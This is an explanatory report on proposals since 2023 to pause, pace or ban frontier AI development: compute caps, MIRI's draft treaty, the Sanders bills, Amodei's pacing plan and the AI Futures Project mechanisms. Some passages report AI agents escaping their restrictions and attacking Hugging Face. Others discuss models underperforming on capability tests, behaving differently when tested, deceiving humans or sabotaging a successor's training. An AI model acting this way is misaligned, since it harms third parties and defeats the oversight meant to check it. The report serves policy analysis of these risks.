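# Would Halting or Restricting AI Development Reduce Risk?

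## What it means to halt, slow or ban AI development

Proposals to halt, slow or ban AI development would restrict work on the most capable systems, usually because their backers believe these systems are improving faster than anyone can learn to control them. The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when an open letter called for developers to pause training for six months. By 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies were also calling for slower progress. Supporters think a restriction would give safety researchers and governments more time. Critics expect it to leave the technology to less careful developers, delay medical and economic benefits, or give too much power to whoever enforces it.

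"A pause" can mean very different things, though people on both sides often argue as if it were one. A company might delay its next model by a month, or a group of countries might outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. The proposals all target frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable in existence at the time.

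### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

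The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to run the network through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, partly with narrower datasets and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters, and put it to use. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes computing power for every answer. Assembling the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions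 of dollars.

The computing power used in AI development is usually called compute. Developers measure the compute of a training run in operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its full rate. A thousand of them running at half that rate would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks.

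A training run needs chips, data, and algorithms that use them to produce a capable model. Chips are the easiest of these for governments to control because so few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Rules can therefore limit how many AI chips factories produce, where the chips go and what their owners run on them. A compute threshold is a rule that bans training runs above a stated number of operations or requires permission for them.

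Algorithms are harder to police than chips because they are ideas. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns that as algorithms improve, any chips that escape a restriction become steadily more powerful. Some proposals therefore limit research as well as chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats policing those research limits as a separate problem.

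A rule that covers one stage of training can leave another unrestricted. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before post-training begins. That measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make the model much better at science or programming. This gap has widened because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way around such a rule. It cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it lets followers catch up with few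 resources. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

### Moratorium, pacing and ban

A moratorium, or pause, halts a defined activity for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A ban prohibits the activity with no planned end. Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping their growth.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about whether to slow, halt or ban its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he dismissed stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a group that has been working on plans for pacing, replied a day later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must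 Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants talks on an international slowdown.

Pacing also differs from safety regulation. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a government could slow frontier AI development without imposing demanding safety requirements on developers. It could also require models to meet certain safety standards without regulating how quickly they improve.

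Any of these measures can apply to a model's development or to its release and use. A rule on release leaves the developer free to build the model and run it in-house. This matters more now that companies use their own models for AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, was starting to happen across the industry. A rule on release alone would not restrict it. That same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that applies at release, by letting the federal government keep an unsafe model off the market. A rule on development, in turn, does nothing about models already in circulation, and nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them for download.

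In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a freeze on state laws that regulate AI. Congress debated a ten-year freeze in 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a later House draft, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, that would override state AI laws for three years. Such a measure restricts state legislatures rather than AI developers. A single bill can do both, as the Senate draft would by blocking unsafe models and overriding state laws.

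### One developer or all of them

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one company or country can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together.

A developer can slow down on its own by what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. The leader slows down, works on safety and speeds up again before anyone overtakes it. It doesn't need anyone's consent, but it can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer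 than any American lead over China.

A developer can also drop out of the race by slowing or stopping even though others will pass it. Carlsmith lists several reasons why a developer might do this. It may judge the risks of continuing too high, or refuse to cause a catastrophe even if somebody else will cause it anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on other developers, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. After dropping out, it could still publish safety research and would have more resources to spend on it. The developers who stay in the race would still pose the danger it dropped out to avoid.

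*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Collective restraint is meant to relieve that pressure. Within one country, a law can bind every company at once, and states exist partly to solve coordination problems that private firms will not solve. Carlsmith rates the chances of national restraint as better than those of international restraint, but still fairly poor. No such authority exists between countries, so governments would have to rely on treaties, inspections, export controls or threats. Carlsmith doubts that a world body strong enough to replace these would be desirable, even if it made AI safer.

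A restriction also needs a way to end, or to let safe work through. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping further progress and "green-lighting" for approving the next step once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler to design, because green-lighting requires safety standards, people who can judge whether a model meets them, and permission to do safety research in the meantime, which usually means experimenting on capable models. Carlsmith doubts that a total stop would hold for decades and prefers a standing system of checks at each new level of capability to a single long pause. People who fear that almost any AI research could lead to a dangerous breakthrough have reason to want only red-lighting, at least at first.

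### The risks, and the comparison with no halt

Three risks come up throughout the debate. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Misuse means people use AI to do harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Concentration of power means a government, company or other small group uses AI to dominate everyone else, for example through mass surveillance and automated policing. Most advocates of a halt worry mainly about loss of control. They want more time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

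Whether a halt lowers risk depends on what would have happened without it. In an example from Carlsmith with invented numbers, two rival countries can each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the more careful country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A halt by the careful country raises the chance from 50% to 60% if the rival would rush ahead regardless, but lowers it from 50% to 10% if the rival would hold back too.

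Much of the argument over halts is about what other people would do, and when. Displacement is development that takes place elsewhere because it was restricted here, and it can cancel the benefit of a restriction or even increase the risk. An overhang is a stock of unused chips or methods that accumulates during a halt and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. Waiting is also dangerous because pandemics and nuclear war can still happen during a halt. To reduce overall risk, a halt has to lower the risk from AI faster than those other risks add up.

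The answer can also differ by risk. A worldwide stop to training might make loss of control less likely but do little about criminals who already have a capable model on their own machines. The effect on concentration of power is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith supports restraint in general but worries that international versions tend to concentrate control over AI among a few actors, and he finds it far from obvious whether some of them would reduce this risk or increase it. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but argue that the present course opens more.

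### The definitions applied to three measures

A six-month pause in training the largest models is a moratorium with an end date, and it restricts one activity. Unless the rule is broader, developers can use the six months to buy chips, test algorithms on small models, refine their existing models and sell access to them. A company that paused alone would either give up some of its lead or drop out of the competition, depending on how far ahead it was. The pause sets no conditions for restarting, so training resumes on the end date whether or not anyone has learned anything about safety.

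A cap on training compute is harder to classify because its severity depends on the threshold. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. This is a severe limit, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could legally repeat a run of that size, although existing models would stay in use. Other proposals are much looser. The caps that Koopmanschap and Barten collected go as high as 10²⁷ operations, which would allow a run about 250 times as large as DeepSeek-R1's.

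Better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same compute, so a fixed cap on compute alone slows progress without ending it, which makes it a form of pacing. Scher and colleagues want a halt, so they propose restricting research as well and keeping both measures in force until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades.

To enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence, regulators would have to forbid the steps that might lead to it, because by the time anyone could confirm that it existed, it would be too late to prevent it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so a ban would in practice need something like their cap and research limits, with a wide margin for error. Not all proposed prohibitions are permanent. Scher and colleagues cite a statement, which tens of thousands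 of people signed in late 2025, that would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly backs building it. By the definitions used here, that is a conditional moratorium. How much it differs from a permanent ban depends on whether anyone could ever meet the condition. Carlsmith objects to standards as high as formal proof of safety because they don't account for the downsides of each further year of waiting.

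## Proposals to pause or ban AI since 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, made the first widely noticed proposal to pause AI development. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, FLI published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. FLI wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders, and joined by all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers could keep improving their existing models and would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit.

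Senator Bernie Sanders's office reports in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists backed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total eventually reached about 30,000. It was never clear which models the pause would cover. FLI did not say how to measure a model's power, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival could not be sure whether the pause covered its next model. In the United States, home to most of the companies concerned, no regulator had clear authority to halt a training run.

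None of the leading developers announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its planned answer to GPT-4, and released a new model, PaLM 2, the same day. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, whose weights developers could download. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, the same month. Investment grew too. In September Amazon agreed to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, took in $4.3 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to April 2023 and $14.5 billion in the quarter to October.

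No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5. But Altman also criticised the letter, and developers usually need many months of preparation between flagship models. Google later reported that its largest Gemini model beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so Gemini was the kind of project that FLI had asked Google to suspend.

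In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members worry about catastrophic risks, hosted a debate on pausing AI among about a dozen invited participants. All thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers could not find one who would argue for a six-month pause itself. Most expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. Some preferred to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous, others wanted one that lasted until a regulator was ready, a few wanted a total stop, and several opposed all of these. Signers had treated the letter as a compromise that let them express support for one of these positions.

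The views of a dozen debaters cannot be taken as those of the letter's 30,000 signers, and some forum members thought the debate missed the letter's purpose. They argued that asking for a pause shows the public that the people asking take the danger seriously, regardless of what six months would achieve in a laboratory. On that view, the letter should be judged by its effect on politics.

### From the next model to superintelligence

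Later proposals dropped the six-month time frame. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023), Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced through a limit on training compute. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several limits proposed by other groups, including 10²⁵ operations from the campaign group PauseAI.

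In October 2025, FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The statement was narrower than FLI's 2023 letter, which covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, so someone could sign it and still welcome the next ordinary model. It did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or which current activities would have to stop.

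It attracted an unusual mix of signatories. Over 30,000 people had signed within days, according to Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), which opposed it. They included Bengio, Russell and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also lists Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The former British defence secretary Des Browne also signed, and explained why in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Browne argues that before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere and found it negligible, while today's AI scientists say they have no technical means of controlling a superintelligence.

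Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected to the condition for lifting the ban. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he argues that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Some institution would therefore need official permission to build it, and Ball expects that institution to be a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police forces. His objection applies most strongly to a demand for proof, but the statement's condition is scientific consensus, which could rest partly on experience with weaker systems. Whether that experience would carry over to superintelligence is a major disagreement among researchers.

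### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, who offer it as an example of how the October statement could be put into practice. MIRI is a research group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

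The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those above 10²², and limits post-training to 10²³. It counts all further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which stops companies from getting around the ceiling by refining their current flagship models.

Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their full rate, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is why Scher and colleagues think a large hidden training run would be too slow to be worth trying. The lower limits would be easier to break, since the same chips would reach 10²³ operations in about five months and 10²² in about two weeks.

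In compute terms, the treaty is much stricter than the 2023 letter. FLI would have let developers train models up to GPT-4's level, and outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the treaty's ceiling. The two proposals differ less in the capability they would allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a twentyfold fall takes about 2.7 years, almost exactly the time between the letter and the draft. If the estimate is right, a developer using late-2025 methods could build something like the original GPT-4 within the treaty's ceiling. The draft would then hold new models to roughly the standard FLI proposed in 2023, although the most advanced models had since moved well beyond it.

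The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an executive council, each with a veto over the technical body that manages the limits. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site, check that the code used only approved techniques, and approve the run in writing. The technical body could stop a run that showed worrying behaviour. It could also exempt safe work, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling. Each government would enforce the rules at home. Members would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and could then disrupt a project by other means.

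Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems put to them and experts agree that their methods work. They also mention a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. This resembles the official institution that Ball warned about, although the draft would postpone it until after the research. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the stricter parts later.

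### Sanders's pause and ban

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its new Astra model. In a post on X headed "Pause AI Development NOW", he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). His main evidence was a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as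 the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and could review models, so its length would depend on how quickly the department could hire staff and finish that work. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. A person who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the summary compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually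 means dissolution.

The ban's definitions are broad. The bill's summary counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also counts any system able to disempower humanity, and MIRI's treaty uses only a test of this kind. Under the performance test, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale are illegal, since they match people at a broad range of tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans "precursor characteristics", among them the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Developers have reported deceptive behaviour in existing models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of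 medical uses, but the new department and the courts would decide which systems were banned.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). They included a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said that the most likely outcome of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Others who share the worry did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the issue but asked for "a more measured approach". Sanders had quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the July incident, but Patel replied that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover.

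The bill had no number yet when Roll Call covered it, and Fortune thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump would also have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. The week the bill came out, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

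### ControlAI and the appeals at the UN

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the 2023 treaty draft, founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti argues that AI developers don't understand how their own systems work, and that the systems' abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of them. Miotti expects a superintelligence to pursue its own objectives and sees no prospect of a technical solution that would keep humans in control. Even if one company found such a solution, another company or country could still build an unsafe system, so Miotti concludes that only an international prohibition would be enough.

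Miotti also argues that governments have to act soon. Advanced AI now depends on a few chip suppliers and on data centres large enough to see from space, but within years, better algorithms and chips could shrink the required resources until nobody could monitor them. This is a good reason to set up monitoring early, but the same improvements would make a permanent ban harder to enforce every year. As evidence that such agreements can work, Miotti notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop anyone from building it, and Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty against their spread.

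ControlAI works mainly with legislators. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and staff since mid-2025. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading a campaign in Britain through the group, with an endorsement from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. An article in PoliticsHome by the sponsor of a British bill mentions a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a weaker position than supporting a ban. Miotti similarly describes more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada as wanting binding limits "up to" a prohibition.

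ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would forbid systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, displace or get around human authorities. Developers who broke the ban would commit a crime punishable by large fines or prison. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting earlier steps towards such systems, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government backing, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often introduce them to raise awareness.

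In the opening week of the UN General Assembly, from 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by FLI's president.

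None of these speakers proposed a general halt. Aguirre welcomed the appeals but called for more practical measures: licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. Companies that failed basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market. This is narrower than FLI's 2023 demand, because a company could keep training larger models if it had a licence and did not hand the work of building their successors to AI.

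### Effects on politics

No government has enacted any of these pauses or bans, so any influence would show in what politicians and companies now propose. Sanders's data-centre bill cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement as reasons to act. MIRI wrote its treaty to give the statement a practical form. The Sanders-Casar bill's test for a system able "to plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment resembles the definition in MIRI's treaty, though that doesn't prove one came from the other. Sobel took a campaign group's text into Parliament. Campaigners have therefore supplied arguments and draft law to willing legislators, but there is little sign that they have won over the governments that control the legislative timetable in Washington or London.

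The letter's effect in 2023 is harder to judge. Two months after it appeared, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. Browne recalls that the summit came just as talk of extinction was spreading beyond scientists. The letter probably helped to spread it, but politicians would have taken an interest in AI without the letter. When it appeared, ChatGPT had been public for four months and GPT-4 had just come out. Britain's response was also much weaker than the one FLI had asked for. As Browne complains, the institute can test a company's models only if the company agrees.

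In 2026, events seem to have influenced governments more than petitions did. In April, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could break into computer systems, and Miotti says this prompted Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews before release. The UN panel gave its warning after the attack on Hugging Face. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, relies on the summer's incidents and on the companies' own promises. Anthropic, for example, had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards.

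Some company leaders have moved closer to supporting a pause. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. By the autumn he was publicly calling for slower progress but still rejected a halt.

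## Proposals to limit the pace of AI progress

A regulator could limit the pace of AI development by setting a capability level that no company may pass before a certain date or before it meets a safety condition. It could also limit the inputs to research, such as the chips a company uses or the help its engineers get from AI. Both approaches need a quantity to measure, a limit on it, and inspectors with access to the companies, since a company can use a new model internally long before the public hears of it.

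### From the June report to Amodei's essay

The idea spread inside the AI companies in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on its use of AI to develop AI. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's model Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors with little human help, which would raise the risk of people losing control. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while alignment research and institutions caught up.

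In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and IFP, an American think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Like Anthropic in June, they wanted the ability to slow down, but someone could sign without believing it was time to do so. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes much of the debate that followed to disagreement about how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes.

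Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the July attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

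### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the company's training methods and finished models. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, but without them a company that had slowed down couldn't know whether its competitors had too.

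The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei expects some steps to be much harder than others and does not insist on taking them in order.

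METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much an embedded evaluator might be able to tell the public. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check most of the reasons for them. That might not be enough for a regulator or a rival company deciding whether to trust a pacing agreement.

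### The AI Futures Project's four mechanisms

In August, a month before Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*. It describes in detail four mechanisms that the US government could impose on companies to pace domestic AI development, and calls them tentative.

The simplest mechanism is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only in-house. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors would only have to check whether any chips were doing other work, and the companies would keep earning revenue. A company could partly get around the pause by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Safety experiments that need compute would also stop unless the rule exempted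 them. The project therefore sees the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready.

Under a second mechanism, the government would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the shares. A company could get around the 70% requirement by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back, or by training on its customers' conversations. The project would forbid both.

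The 25% is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its research than any regulator does. The project would require companies to publish the code and results, so a company that did capability research on those chips would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But the company might then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less informative about its real models. The project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share only if the published work proves useful for safety.

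Even with honest companies, fixed shares have two weaknesses. They do not limit total compute, so a company that doubled its chips could also double the compute it spent on capabilities. The project also expects fixed shares to delay progress mostly early on, while models are still relatively weak, and would prefer more of the delay to come later. It wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares based on the results. Companies might make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability emerged.

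A third mechanism restricts which models can do AI research. For example, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. Auditors would check a model's age and decide whether its work counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety would help researchers but give companies a reason to relabel other research as exempt. The rule would also have to specify whether a retrained old model counts as new.

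The age limit has the unusual advantage that its effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest one, so companies lose little. If AI is rapidly improving itself, the gap is large and the rule slows research a great deal. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen therefore have less reason to object. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage its successor's training.

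In the long run, the project prefers a cap on assessed risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. Unlike the other mechanisms, this cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, because either would lower its assessed risk, and would let it move faster when it had good evidence of safety.

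The 1% figure is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The project concedes the threshold is enormously high but thinks that even keeping risk below it might be hard.

Of these proposals, a risk cap relies most on judgement. METR's existing assessments do not put numbers on risk, so assessors would first have to learn how to do this, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use the cap to punish a company it disliked, and an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. Compute shares are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and an auditor can count chips.

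The project recommends starting with the pause, or skipping it if dangerous capabilities still seem far off. The government would then adopt either compute shares or the age limit, and move to a risk cap once it had competent assessors. In August the project's members were confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI fully automates software engineering, which their median forecasts placed between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately, but all wanted at least a moderate trial.

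### Capability checkpoints

Amodei prefers capability checkpoints. When a model reaches a certain level of ability, its developer would take enough time to align and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm the result before development continued. A company with its safeguards ready might face hardly any delay, while one that had neglected them could wait for months.

This is similar to a risk cap, but a test result, rather than an estimated chance of catastrophe, triggers the review. Tests are easier to repeat and compare, but evaluators still have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Companies would have an incentive to make their models underperform, as they would under compute shares. A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this awareness to increase as models improve.

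Checkpoints also need an agreed measure of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in late November that Anthropic had said it preferred capability evaluations but had not named a concrete metric.

### How to measure pace

One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

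The index's growth rate is less certain for recent months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own version of the scores, which rose by about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, in early 2026. Earlier, a gain of that size had taken about six months. Growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, or to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. A regulator who wanted to cap growth would have to decide which of these figures was right. A nine-month age limit would keep research models about 12 points behind the frontier at the old rate, 22 at the middle rate and 51 at the highest.

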